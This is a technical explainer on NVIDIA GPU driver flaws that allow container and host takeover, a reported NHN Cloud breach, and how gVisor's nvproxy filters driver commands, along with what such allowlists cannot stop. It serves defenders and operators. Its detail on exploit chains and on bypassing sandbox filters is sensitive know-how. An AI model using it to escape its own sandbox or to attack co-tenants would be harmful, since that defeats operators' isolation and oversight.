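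Even the null-pointer bug alone could hurt other users. The killed process still held several of the driver's locks, so most new calls to the driver hung. A single job could therefore make the GPUs unusable for every other job on the host, though an operator would notice. Administrators can set Linux to halt the whole machine after an oops. That would have stopped the takeover, but it would also let any GPU job that found such a bug crash the host at will.

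### The repair and how long it took

NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23300 by skipping the steps that need a GPU when no GPU is associated with the memory. For the use-after-free, it added a function that keeps the thread's record in memory that survives a kernel oops. But Quarkslab found that, in the published code, NVIDIA seemed to use the new function only in the operation that had been part of the attack. Other operations still put the record on the stack. Quarkslab had not tested them, but thought they might be vulnerable in the same way if another bug caused an oops there.

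If that is right, a future null-pointer error in one of those operations might again lead to control of the kernel when combined with the old way of keeping records, even though a developer would reasonably classify it as just a crash.

A driver flaw can stay open for months after someone reports it. Quarkslab reported bugs in NVIDIA's driver to the company on 18 June 2025. In mid-July NVIDIA said it could not reproduce them, and Quarkslab sent more detail and a smaller test program. On 8 August NVIDIA said that fixes would come by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab not to disclose the bugs until then. Quarkslab declined, citing the 90 days that vendors normally get before disclosure, but eventually agreed to wait until 23 October. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October.

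That was 113 days after the report and about three months before the date NVIDIA had first proposed. The deadline is probably why it came sooner. During those 113 days, operators of shared GPU machines had no way to know the flaw existed, and an attacker who found it independently would have faced no specific defence against it.

A fix protects a host only once it is installed, and drivers are awkward to update. A new version of the container toolkit takes effect the next time a container starts, but to replace a driver's loaded kernel module, an administrator must first stop every program using it, and many just restart the machine. Someone may therefore have to decide whether to interrupt a training run that has three weeks left.

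### From a single machine to a shared cloud

Other work from the same year included the step missing from the laptop demonstration, an escape from a container to the host. Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025), in *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the Hexacon security conference, presented a kernel exploit against NVIDIA's GPU driver that led to container escape and to attacks on other tenants of an AI cloud. NVIDIA credits the two researchers, who work for IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team, with finding CVE-2025-33219, which probably came from the same research.

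This result is to be expected when all the tenants' containers depend on one host driver. A flaw in the driver directly puts one host at risk. The risk to the rest of the cloud depends on what that host is trusted to do, including which credentials it stores and which networks it can reach.

Severity scores can hide how much of the host a driver flaw puts at risk. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) lists the use-after-free at 7.0, well below the 9.0 of the worst toolkit flaws. The attacker needs a local account with few privileges, the attack is difficult, and success means a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The entry also lists the flaw's "scope" as "unchanged", a judgement that the damage stays inside the area for which the faulty component was already responsible.

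On a desktop computer that judgement is reasonable, because the kernel was responsible for everything anyway. On a machine whose containers are meant to keep strangers' jobs apart, the same flaw breaks a boundary that the score doesn't account for. Changing only the scope rating would raise the score from 7.0 to 7.8 under the standard's formula. The difficulty of the attack also lowers the score, which is fair. But an operator who sorts updates by score might install a toolkit fix at once and leave the driver until next month, although either flaw can give an outsider root access to the host.

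### What one CVE number can cover

Descriptions of driver flaws are usually brief. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, the official record of a flaw in the Windows and Linux drivers, states only that a user could cause "improper access to GPU resources". The possible results range from a crash to running code with higher privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.8 and a publication date of 26 May.

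LevelBlue, a security company, tried to find out what lay behind this sentence. It took two Windows versions of the driver, one from before the May update and one that included it, and compared the compiled code function by function. It concentrated on 35 functions and identified 19 security fixes. They included the following:

- Fourteen command handlers had read the caller's data before making sure that it was the kind of data they expected. The new version looks for a fixed number at the start and rejects the request if the number is wrong.
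- One function could store pointers for different kinds of request in the same slot, so that one thread might overwrite a pointer another thread was relying on. NVIDIA gave one kind of request a slot of its own.
- One handler looked at a single flag to decide whether an object was ready for use. It could miss objects that were only half set up or already on their way to deletion.
- A size limit was 16 bytes too generous, which allowed a write beyond the end of a structure.
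- After certain errors, the driver returned without releasing a lock. A program that caused the error often enough could block others indefinitely.

These are ordinary omissions of the kind programmers make in any large C codebase. The first looks like a single omission that spread as developers copied one handler to write the next. Such a mistake would probably make a program outside the kernel crash or give a wrong answer, but in the driver it may give an attacker control of the machine.

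LevelBlue's analysis deserves some caution because the company inferred the consequences from the code and did not demonstrate an attack. It also used its own judgement to match fixes to CVE numbers, and NVIDIA's description is too vague to check the matches against. LevelBlue goes too far in describing the fixed number in the fourteen handlers as a way of authenticating requests. The number can catch data of the wrong type, but a hostile program can supply it too, because it is the same for everyone and can be read from the driver.

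LevelBlue examined only the Windows driver, but most machine-learning servers run Linux. NVIDIA builds its Windows and Linux drivers largely from common code, and the official record names both systems, so at least some of these errors very likely existed on Linux, though it is unclear which ones.

Other records show how widely the effects of driver flaws vary. stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026) covers a Linux-only flaw from the same day in May, which a local user with few privileges could exploit without much difficulty. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198* describes a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. It could leak sensitive memory to an advanced attacker. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) covers access to memory beyond the permitted bounds, with a score of 7.3.

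| Flaw | Driver | Error | Does NVIDIA list a gain in privileges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23277 | Linux and Windows | Memory access out of bounds | No |
| CVE-2025-23280 | Linux | Use-after-free | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Linux and Windows | Improper access to GPU resources | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24194 | Linux | Improper handling of permissions | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Linux | Race condition | No |

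A flaw with a "no" in the last column can still be serious. For CVE-2025-23277, NVIDIA lists data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, but the US government's assessment in the same record rates the technical impact as "total". A flaw that leaks the contents of memory can do serious harm even if it gives the attacker no extra privileges. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights through a small leak would take a long time, but a password or an access key for the storage that holds the weights may be only a few dozen bytes long.

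### Ninety-eight flaws in one bulletin

On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA published a bulletin covering 98 CVEs in its display driver, the package that includes the kernel driver, according to the Japanese security news site Security NEXT (*NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*, 2026). NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium. Flaws in its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among virtual machines, brought the total to 114. The errors included out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, integer overflows, null pointers, faulty access control and type confusion. They affected firmware and the kernel-mode parts of the Windows and Linux drivers, among other components.

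A Linux server in a data centre would have had fewer than 98 flaws, because the figure combines two operating systems and, as Security NEXT notes, the flaws that apply depend on the user's environment. The server would still have had the flaws that applied to it on 29 September, the day before the bulletin, even if its administrator had installed every update that NVIDIA had announced. Some of the people who reported those flaws had presumably known about them for weeks or months, as Quarkslab had.

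The figure of 98 depends on at least two things besides how bad the driver is and how fast it is getting worse, so it doesn't directly measure either.

A driver's CVE count depends partly on how hard people look for flaws. A neglected program can be full of errors and have no CVEs. When more researchers examine a driver, or the same researchers get better tools, the count rises even though the code has not changed. It may also rise because the vendor has started to search its own code seriously, which is good for users in the long run.

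The number of CVEs in a bulletin also depends on how many errors NVIDIA groups under each one. If LevelBlue matched its findings correctly, CVE-2026-24190 covers corrections in at least sixteen functions. The two bugs in the laptop demonstration each have their own CVE. A vendor that numbered every corrected function separately would publish more alarming bulletins even if its code were no worse.

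AI-assisted bug finding probably contributed to the 98 flaws in the September 2026 bulletin, but a direct link to the display driver is not documented. NVIDIA does credit an automated tool, the Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine, for CVE-2025-33250, along with Tencent Xuanwu Lab's XlabAI team and three people. It is unclear from the credit which product was at fault or how the tool and the people divided the work, and one credit for a 2025 CVE can't account for the 98 flaws.

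For someone deciding whether to run untrusted jobs on a shared host, it matters less than one might think whether worse code or better searching explains the number of flaws. The flaws were in the driver either way, and 63 of them were serious. Better searching should eventually leave fewer to find, but the 2026 bulletins show no sign of that yet.

### The break-in at NHN Cloud

In December 2026, a South Korean cloud company reported a real attack on GPU drivers. Researchers' demonstrations alone don't show that such attacks happen in practice.

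An attacker used security flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to get into a hypervisor at NHN Cloud, which runs the national AI data centre in Gwangju. According to 央视's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud published a notice about the unauthorised access and malicious software on 6 December. Some customers' virtual servers showed traces of external communication, but the company had not confirmed any leak of personal information.

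According to *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, the driver flaw gave the attacker access to an internal container environment, and the attacker moved from there to the hypervisor. NHN Cloud responded by blocking two external addresses, switching off a machine the attacker had used as a relay and revoking credentials that might have leaked. It also shut down the API of a management tool it had found to be compromised.

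The site serves about 200 institutions and commercial customers, and NHN Cloud did not state in its notice how many the break-in affected. Anyone who controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of the virtual machines it runs. A customer who kept model weights in a virtual server on an affected host could therefore have had them stolen through no fault of its own, though nobody has reported such a theft.

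A good deal is missing from the account. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), which compares two earlier reports on the notice, lists what NHN Cloud had not disclosed by 7 December. The list includes the CVE number, the driver version, the privileges that the attacker needed and the route from the container to the hypervisors. The company did not connect the break-in to the earlier flaws in the container toolkit. Antipov (2026), in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*, reports that nobody has established a link to the flaws of September 2026 either. (Antipov's article counts only five high-severity driver flaws in that disclosure. The Japanese figures are more credible, since they come with a breakdown by severity that adds up.)

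The accounts describe a driver flaw letting the attacker in, which is odd because such a flaw normally helps an attacker get out of a container. NVIDIA's driver takes commands from programs on the same machine, not from the internet. Either the attacker could already run something there, perhaps as a paying customer or with a stolen account, or the summaries have compressed several steps into one. The notice as reported does not explain this.

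The more important gap is how the attacker reached the hypervisor. KBY Technologies offers a plausible explanation, which it labels as its own. The driver flaw could have given the attacker control of the kernel that the containers shared with their host. If that kernel also ran the hypervisor, the attacker would have needed no further flaw to reach the virtual machines.

Another possibility is that the attacker took over a container host and found a way to log in to other machines from there, in which case the hypervisors need not have had a flaw. NHN Cloud's response suggests this, since the company revoked credentials and closed off a management tool. The evidence is thin, however, because the company might equally have taken these steps as a precaution, or the attacker might have broken into the tool separately.

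The two explanations call for different repairs. If the driver and the hypervisor shared a kernel, a flaw in the containers' driver also put the customers' virtual machines at risk, and the remedy is to move the containers to other hardware. If the attacker moved through the management tool, separate hardware would not have been enough, because the GPU host had a key to the rest of the data centre.

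## How does gVisor filter a program's access to the GPU driver?

gVisor gives a sandboxed program imitation GPU device files and passes on only those driver commands that its developers have written code to handle. To exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, a job has to send the commands that trigger it, so each command that gVisor refuses may put some flaws out of reach.

### Why the sentry forwards commands

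gVisor's developers call it an application kernel, to distinguish it from hypervisors and system call filters. The sentry may make system calls to the host while it handles a program's call, but it doesn't simply hand the call over. The May 2024 version of gVisor's *GPU Support*, the project's guide for users, gives a Linux flaw known as CVE-2022-0185 as an example. The system calls that an attacker would need go to gVisor's own version of namespaces, so they never reach the faulty code in the host's kernel. This protection stays in place when the program also has a GPU.

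Reimplementing NVIDIA's driver would be harder than reimplementing Linux's system calls. NVIDIA may change its driver's commands in any release, while Linux keeps its system calls stable for decades. Much of the driver's work is also completed on the card, partly by closed firmware, and the host's driver already controls the card. The guide therefore describes nvproxy as a passthrough driver, which does not imitate the logic of NVIDIA's driver, so for the GPU alone, gVisor works much like the filters that its developers contrast it with.

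### Following one ioctl

Suppose libcuda.so wants to know the GPU's name. It fills in a structure with a command number, a handle for the GPU and the address where the driver should put the answer, and then makes an ioctl on `/dev/nvidiactl`. Under gVisor, the following happens:

1. The sentry intercepts the ioctl, as it does every system call. The program's `/dev/nvidiactl` belongs to nvproxy, which opened the host's real file when the program opened the imitation.
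2. nvproxy looks up the ioctl's number in a table for the installed driver version. The entry points to a handler, a piece of code written for that ioctl.
3. The handler copies the program's structure into the sentry's memory, together with everything the structure points to.
4. It replaces the program's addresses with the addresses of the copies.
5. The sentry makes the ioctl on the host's file. NVIDIA's driver carries out the command and writes its answer into the copies.
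6. The handler copies the answer back to the program's memory.

Each time a program opens a device file, nvproxy opens a separate file on the host. If two programs shared one host file, NVIDIA's driver would treat them as a single program.

Step 4 is necessary for security as well as for correct results. The driver receives the command from the sentry, so it would treat any address in it as a location in the sentry's memory. If nvproxy forwarded an address unchanged, a hostile program might be able to choose which part of the sentry's memory the driver read or overwrote. For example, one command for profiling tools uses a structure that contains the address of a list of operations on the GPU's registers. *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026), a proposed change to gVisor, adds a handler that copies the list and rewrites the address. luiscape also mentions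 an automated test that stops developers from marking a structure that contains an address as safe to copy unchanged.

When the handler copies a structure, it also prevents the program from changing that data while the driver is reading it. This rules out one form of the time-of-check to time-of-use error that affected the container toolkit, but only for data that nvproxy copies.

Some structures also contain file numbers. A program refers to its open files by number, and its file 7 may be file 31 in the sentry. The handlers in gVisor's *uvm.go* (2023), the source code for the unified memory device, look up the program's number and check that it belongs to the right kind of NVIDIA file. If it does, they replace it with the sentry's number for the duration of the call. Otherwise, the program gets an error.

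When step 2 finds no entry, nvproxy logs a warning and returns an "invalid argument" error, and the host's driver never receives the command. nvproxy generally can't forward a command without a handler, because the handler specifies how long the structure is and which bytes in it are addresses. The design therefore results in an allowlist, which permits the listed commands and refuses all others. In the June 2023 proposal for nvproxy, gVisor's engineers called this restriction implicit.

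gVisor's developers chose the commands on the list by observing programs. They proposed recording the ioctls that representative CUDA programs use, then adding any that nvproxy logged as unknown. The 2024 guide describes much the same process and says the list is kept short because it has to be maintained across driver versions. A command is therefore on the list because common CUDA programs need it, whether or not the NVIDIA driver code that handles it is sound.

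gVisor's engineers also considered refusing suspicious values inside permitted commands. They expected this to slow development, and they warned that such rules would be hard to add after launch because they might break programs already in use. They also couldn't tell how much the rules would help, because NVIDIA disclosed driver flaws every three or four months with too little detail to work out which ones a filter would have stopped.

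### Commands inside commands

The proposal includes a recording of a minimal CUDA program on one virtual machine. The program used 14 kinds of ioctl for nvidia.ko and 10 for nvidia-uvm.ko. Two of the 14 each cover many different operations, so the surface to defend is larger than these counts suggest.

The NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC command creates an object in the driver. The program supplies a class number, which determines what the driver creates and what other data it expects. Channels and GPU address spaces, for example, have different classes. nvproxy needs separate support for each class. Some classes belong to a particular generation of GPU, as names like TURING_COMPUTE_A suggest, so a new generation can add classes that nvproxy doesn't yet support. This is presumably one reason why gVisor supports only selected cards. Its 2024 guide lists the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100, and *package nvproxy*,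 the documentation for gVisor's source code, still listed the same five in July 2025.

The other is NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, which the proposal calls "essentially another level of ioctls". Its structure contains a second command number and the address of a second structure. Most of the recorded commands retrieve information, such as the GPU's name or the state of its error correction, while a few change something, such as whether a channel is scheduled to run.

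| What nvproxy has to recognise | Example | Number in the 2023 recording |
|---|---|---|
| ioctls for nvidia.ko | Map GPU memory | 14 |
| ioctls for nvidia-uvm.ko | Register a GPU | 10 |
| Classes of new objects | A channel | 13 |
| Commands inside NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL | Read the GPU's name | 55 |

The engineers could not find nine of the 55 control commands in NVIDIA's published source code and thought those nine might exist only in the closed-source driver.

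By April 2026 nvproxy recognised many more control commands. ibondarenko1, an outside contributor, counted 183 with handlers in *nvproxy*, a change they proposed to gVisor. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first covers one small program and the second covers everything nvproxy can handle. But growth is to be expected, because developers extend the list whenever a useful program fails.

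ibondarenko1 also found that the allowlist had gaps. For two groups of control commands, nvproxy copied up to a megabyte of data from the program and forwarded it without knowing what it contained. (This presumably works because the data has no addresses in it that need replacing.) The commands are undocumented, and the proposed change would have refused both groups.

A gVisor maintainer agreed with the aim but was unsure whether the change would break anything. The libraries shipped with driver version 525 still used one of the groups, although most users on Google's Kubernetes service had since moved to version 580 or later. The contributor had suggested checking individual commands if anyone needed them. The maintainer replied that this was impossible, because nobody outside NVIDIA knew what valid data looked like. The exchange ended on 11 April with a request for a colleague's opinion.

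ibondarenko1 overstates what happens to the other 183, though, in describing nvproxy as validating their parameters. A handler has to know a structure's size and where its addresses are. In the simplest handlers in the unified memory code, that is all there is to it: they copy the structure in, call the driver and copy the structure out, with no judgement on whether the values make sense. ibondarenko1 also holds up gVisor's proxy for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, as a stricter model that checks every parameter. gVisor's *TPU Support* doesn't bear this out, since it describes that proxy as passing ioctls through "with minimal intervention" as well.

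A second allowlist applies to the sentry itself, in case an attacker takes it over. gVisor uses seccomp-bpf, a Linux feature that limits the system calls a process can make, to block any ioctl that nvproxy doesn't support. This filter can check an ioctl's number but not the class or control command in the structure passed with it.

### Permissions by capability

GPU jobs differ in the commands they need. NVIDIA's container toolkit groups driver features into what it calls capabilities. According to NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker*, these control which driver libraries and programs the toolkit mounts in a container, and a container that doesn't request specific capabilities gets "utility" and "compute".

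gVisor has adopted these groups for its filters. The July 2025 documentation shows that nvproxy takes a set of capabilities when it starts and builds the seccomp filter to match. An operator can then support graphics on one machine without opening the graphics commands to a training job on another. The 2023 proposal had ruled out graphics altogether.

luiscape's change of April 2026 adds a capability for profiling, which developers use to find out why a GPU program is slow. Profiling tools read detailed counters of the card's activity, and if two containers share a card, one could use those counters to learn about the other's work. luiscape therefore made profiling something that an operator has to request by name. The word "all" in gVisor's setting would not include it. A maintainer's review was largely favourable, but an automated check then failed because the change named a structure that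 does not exist in NVIDIA's driver.

Researchers have legitimate uses for a profiler, but an attacker in a neighboring container can use one to spy. If gVisor applied one allowlist to every user, it would have to block profiling for researchers or allow it for attackers too. Capabilities let the operator decide whether to allow profiling, since the operator may know who is using the machine.

### Memory that nvproxy can't copy

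Copying works for short control structures. It doesn't work for memory that the program and the GPU both use while the program runs.

Mapping ordinary GPU memory takes two calls, an ioctl and then mmap. gVisor's engineers found that the driver accepts these calls from different processes, so the sentry can make the ioctl and gVisor can map the memory into the program in its usual way.

Unified memory is harder because the sentry can't intercept the page fault that the card raises when the GPU needs a page from the CPU's memory. The sentry therefore can't detect when to copy data. The engineers concluded that nvproxy had to map the host's real unified memory device into the program, as an ordinary container would.

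The sentry and the program therefore both use a file that the driver normally expects only one process to use. The handler for the first command on that file adds a flag that permits sharing, and removes the flag from the reply if the program hadn't set it.

The driver also requires the address of each unified memory mapping to equal its position in the file. The sentry has to obey the same rule for its own mappings, and something else may already be at that address. The consequences depend on how gVisor runs the program:

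- In its process-based modes, the program has a process of its own. A collision affects only operations in which the sentry has to touch the memory, such as reading from a file straight into it.
- In the mode based on KVM, Linux's virtualisation feature, each mapping has to go through the sentry's addresses first, so a collision prevents the program from getting the mapping at all.

In KVM mode, the sentry would also have had to work out how the processor should cache each piece of GPU memory, and a mistake could cause unpredictable failures. The 2023 proposal postponed KVM support and required gVisor to refuse GPU support in any mode that couldn't handle it.

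A program can also have the GPU use memory the program already owns, such as a buffer of training images. It sends the driver the buffer's address, and the driver pins the pages there, which stops the kernel from moving or reusing them. A copy would not work, because the GPU needs access to what the program later writes to the buffer. The sentry therefore reserves a range of its own addresses, maps the program's actual pages there in the right order, and gives the driver that range. The sentry can release the addresses after the call, but it must keep the pages until the program frees the driver's object.

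It's hard to tell when that happens, because a program can release the buffer indirectly by freeing an object above it in the driver's tree. nvproxy therefore needs its own record of the objects, which gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) includes. The proposal mentioned that such a record could also be used to check every handle a program sends, in case the driver itself didn't separate programs well enough.

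### Isolation between GPU jobs

The proposal's two non-goals were graphics and any isolation of GPU workloads, or sharing of a GPU between them, "beyond that provided by the driver and hardware".

When two customers' jobs share an H100 from separate gVisor sandboxes, each job has its own sentry, and gVisor keeps their files and processes apart. But NVIDIA's driver and the card determine whether one job can read the other's GPU memory, as they do with ordinary containers.

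gVisor's TPU guide gives a reason that applies equally to GPUs. gVisor imitates the Linux kernel, and Linux itself has limited control over how an external device isolates memory or schedules its work. The engineers could still refuse features that made matters worse. In 2023 they considered blocking NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once, because NVIDIA promised that it would protect the programs' memory from each other but not that it would contain their errors.

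### Driver versions and urgent updates

nvproxy's handlers depend on the exact layout of NVIDIA's structures. If a new driver release adds four bytes near the start of a structure, every later field moves, and a handler written for the old layout will take the wrong bytes for an address. NVIDIA makes no promise to avoid such changes. The 2023 proposal quotes a comment on NVIDIA's own code repository, according to which the interface has no stability guarantees "whatsoever".

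In an ordinary container, NVIDIA's libraries and kernel driver are compatible because they come from the same release. nvproxy sits between the two and must be compatible with both, so it keeps a separate set of tables for each driver version it supports and returns an error if the host has any other version.

gVisor adds support for a driver version when Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a managed Kubernetes service, adds it, and may drop support when GKE does. This keeps the number of tables manageable, but a company running gVisor in its own data centre depends on GKE's timetable even if it doesn't use GKE.

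The guide stresses that operators must install driver updates promptly with or without gVisor, because nvproxy passes permitted commands straight to the driver. But nvproxy can delay those updates. An operator who wanted the driver fixes of September 2026 first had to check that their copy of gVisor listed the new driver. If it didn't, they had to wait for a gVisor release that did, run the GPU jobs without gVisor in the meantime, or leave them on a driver whose flaws NVIDIA had just announced.

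gVisor also has a setting that makes nvproxy assume a particular driver version. This can bridge the gap if the two releases use identical structures, as neighbouring releases often may. To be sure, someone has to compare NVIDIA's source code for both, which few operators will do in an emergency. If they guess wrong, nvproxy may misread the very addresses it is supposed to replace.

### Starting a container under CDI

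A container needs NVIDIA's user-space libraries before nvproxy can work. gVisor's engineers considered reproducing the container toolkit's work in runsc, gVisor's replacement for runc, but thought it simplest to use the toolkit itself. Because of that choice, the toolkit flaw that Wiz reported in 2024 could affect gVisor containers.

The sentry supplies its own `/dev` and `/proc` directories. A sandboxed program therefore doesn't see the device files that the toolkit adds on the host, so runsc has to create matching ones inside the sandbox.

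For a long time, runsc looked for the toolkit's old hook to decide whether to prepare the host, call nvidia-container-cli and create device files. In *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, a draft change to gVisor, a7i explains that this check fails with newer configurations because the just-in-time form of CDI removes the hook and writes the devices and mounts directly into the container's configuration. Because runsc found no hook, it skipped all three steps.

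The 2024 guide therefore lists only the legacy mode of NVIDIA's runtime as supported. Just-in-time CDI is now the toolkit's default, so a new installation may not work with gVisor until an administrator switches it to legacy mode. Under a7i's draft, runsc would prepare the host whenever a container requests a GPU by any method, but would call nvidia-container-cli only in legacy mode. GKE avoids the issue because it uses its own software to add GPUs to containers.

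### Speed and users

gVisor's developers have claimed from the start that nvproxy costs very little speed, but they have not backed this up with published measurements. The 2024 guide calls the overhead "negligible", and gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, the project's home page, promises "near-native performance". Neither gives a figure.

The argument for the claim is reasonable. Perot (2023) pointed out in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* that most communication with a GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds no work. A small delay on each ioctl therefore hardly matters in a long calculation. The claim is less certain for short jobs, which spend more of their time creating objects and mapping memory, and for jobs that read many small files through the sentry. An AI agent that starts hundreds of brief GPU programs could fall into both groups.

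Perot's article showed that an image generator and its web interface could run on an NVIDIA T4 inside gVisor. Perot explained that sandboxing was useful because many models available online at the time used Python's Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. Even trustworthy software could therefore be dangerous with an untrusted model. Perot also noted that gVisor does not sandbox the Docker image build, which is when the generator's dependencies were installed, so a malicious package could have acted before the sandbox existed.

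Google is the clearest production user. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes a service that uses gVisor, among other technologies, to protect machines from untrusted code, and the maintainer's remark about driver versions shows that GKE customers use nvproxy. gVisor's home page mentions many popular applications in production but doesn't name them or state how many use a GPU.

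## What can allowlists of devices and driver commands not stop?

An allowlist can't stop a program from exploiting a flaw in a command that the list permits. GPU jobs need many of the NVIDIA driver's commands, so even a carefully written list is likely to leave some faulty code reachable. Some allowlists also check less than operators may expect, because one permitted request can carry any of dozens of commands.

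### Four levels of control

An operator can restrict a GPU job at four levels:

- Device files: which GPU files the container can open.
- Driver capabilities: which groups of features, such as computing or graphics, the container receives.
- ioctl numbers: which kinds of request a program can send through an open file.
- Contents: which command, object class and field values the program can put in the structure that accompanies an ioctl.

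In an ordinary container, the container toolkit or the runtime adds the chosen device files, and the host's kernel refuses to open any others. gVisor exposes only the three kinds of device file that CUDA needs. Its 2024 guide lists some of the files it leaves out, including those for display output and for splitting a GPU into separate instances.

In gVisor, capabilities restrict the commands that a job can send, but NVIDIA's toolkit uses them only to choose which libraries and programs to mount. The toolkit's capabilities therefore offer little security. A container without the graphics libraries can still send graphics commands, because a program can bring its own library or call the driver directly, as Quarkslab's engineers did.

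Ordinary containers usually have no further allowlists. According to the documentation for gVisor's source code, nvproxy has four for each driver version: ioctls for nvidia.ko, ioctls for nvidia-uvm.ko, control commands and object classes.

| What someone could check | Who checks it in an ordinary container | Who checks it in gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Device files | Host's kernel | The sentry |
| Driver capabilities | Toolkit, for libraries and programs only | nvproxy |
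| ioctl numbers | NVIDIA's driver | nvproxy, with a seccomp filter behind it |
| Commands and object classes | NVIDIA's driver | nvproxy, then NVIDIA's driver |
| Field values | NVIDIA's driver | Mostly NVIDIA's driver |

### Two requests with the same number

Suppose a cloud company lets a customer's training job use one of the eight GPUs in a server. The job runs in gVisor and sends two requests, one for the GPU's name and one for the driver to carry out a list of operations on the GPU's registers. Profiling tools also send the second kind of request, but it could help the customer spy on another job.

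1. Device files: both requests go through `/dev/nvidiactl`, which every CUDA program has to open, so both pass.
2. Driver capabilities: the operator has granted "compute" and "utility", and nvproxy has prepared its lists to match. Nothing has yet distinguished the two requests.
3. ioctl numbers: both requests are NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL ioctls. CUDA can't work without this ioctl, so both pass again.
4. Contents: nvproxy reads the command number in each structure. It forwards the request for the name. Under the change that luiscape proposed in April 2026, it would refuse the register operations because the operator has not granted the profiling capability.

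A sandbox that checked only device files and ioctl numbers would have forwarded both. It also couldn't distinguish between the object classes inside NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC, or between the memory operations that NV_ESC_RM_VID_HEAP_CONTROL selects with its own function number.

If the operator granted profiling, nvproxy would forward the list of register operations. luiscape describes no check on the registers in that list, so NVIDIA's driver would have to block any unsafe operations.

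The device list also depends on the driver. `/dev/nvidiactl` isn't tied to one card, so the driver has to help keep the job away from the other seven GPUs. Tenable's *CVE-2021-1056* describes a flaw where nvidia.ko did not fully follow the file permissions meant to separate GPUs. The flaw affected every version of the Linux driver at the time and could disclose information. Even a correct device list could therefore have failed to isolate the job from the other GPUs.

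### Why seccomp can't read the command

A program makes an ioctl call by passing three numbers, which identify an open file, a driver command and the address of a structure in memory. A seccomp filter, which Linux runs before it carries out a system call, receives those numbers but can't read the structure itself. The filter could receive the same three numbers for both requests in the example.

Even if the filter followed the address, another thread in the same program could replace the harmless command with a forbidden one after the check but before the driver read it. This would be the same kind of time-of-check to time-of-use error that affected the container toolkit.

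nvproxy avoids both problems because it checks the sentry's copy of the structure and gives the driver that same copy.

### If an attacker takes over the sentry

nvproxy checks commands and classes inside the sentry, so an attacker who controls the sentry can bypass those checks. The seccomp filter on the sentry would still block most system calls and any ioctl number that nvproxy doesn't support. But the filter can't read the structures passed to an ioctl, and gVisor's engineers acknowledged that this limits how well it protects the host in this situation. The attacker could send any command that fits inside a permitted ioctl, including the register operations that nvproxy had refused.

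To get that far, the attacker needs a flaw in the sentry. The sentry is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. But NVIDIA's structures contain raw addresses, and some of the code that handles them must bypass Go's usual protections. Four of nvproxy's source files have "unsafe" in their names for this reason. GPU support therefore adds code that Go protects least, and also weakens the next barrier an attacker would face after exploiting that code.

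gVisor's guide is too optimistic on this point. According to the guide, seccomp filters will block the calls needed to exploit a flaw in any feature that nvproxy doesn't implement. This is true of a feature with its own ioctl number. For an unsupported command inside NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, only nvproxy stands in the way.

### Flaws in commands that CUDA needs

Even if the sentry has no flaws, nvproxy has to let CUDA programs create channels, map memory and free objects. If NVIDIA's code for one of these operations has a flaw, nvproxy will forward the request that triggers it. gVisor's guide describes the sandbox as "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's driver than against flaws in Linux. Google Cloud gives GKE Sandbox customers a similar warning and tells them not to use GPU time-sharing, in which jobs take turns on a card, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate sandboxed jobs from each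 other.

An allowlist also checks each request separately, but some driver flaws depend on two requests at once, such as freeing a block of memory and mapping it. CUDA would stop working if nvproxy refused either request. nvproxy's developers could block only the dangerous combination if they knew which one the driver mishandles, but then NVIDIA could fix the driver instead.

### Would nvproxy have blocked known flaws?

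gVisor's maintainers do not appear to have published a list of the NVIDIA driver flaws that nvproxy blocks or lets through. Their guide names three flaws that gVisor still stops when nvproxy is on, but these were in Linux, in runc and in a Qualcomm graphics driver. One reason may be the lack of detail in NVIDIA's bulletins, which gVisor's designers had noted in 2023.

gVisor's rules for reporting flaws may be another reason. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* limits reports to problems that would not also occur in a different sandbox. An NVIDIA driver flaw that a program can reach through nvproxy usually affects ordinary containers too, so a researcher who found one would normally report it to NVIDIA.

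Public information allows an educated guess about whether gVisor's nvproxy would have blocked the two flaws that Quarkslab combined in 2025. The null-pointer error, CVE-2025-23300, began with the ioctl UVM_MAP_EXTERNAL_ALLOCATION, which nvproxy has to permit because it is one of the ten unified-memory ioctls in gVisor's recording of a minimal CUDA program. But Quarkslab also needed an object of the class NV01_MEMORY_DEVICELESS, which is memory that belongs to no GPU, and that class is not among the 13 in the recording. If nvproxy's developers had not added it by 2025, a program in gVisor could not have created the object or triggered the error. Quarkslab did not test this, and nvproxy's lists have grown since 2023.

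The use-after-free, CVE-2025-23280, would have been much harder to filter out. Blocking deviceless memory would have stopped Quarkslab's way of triggering it, but a crash during an operation that CUDA needs, such as ordinary memory mapping, could also have triggered it. The attack also relied on opening a GPU's device file, which an ioctl allowlist does not cover.

The device list might have helped more, because gVisor doesn't expose the webcam that Quarkslab's demonstration needed.

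### The case for a shorter list

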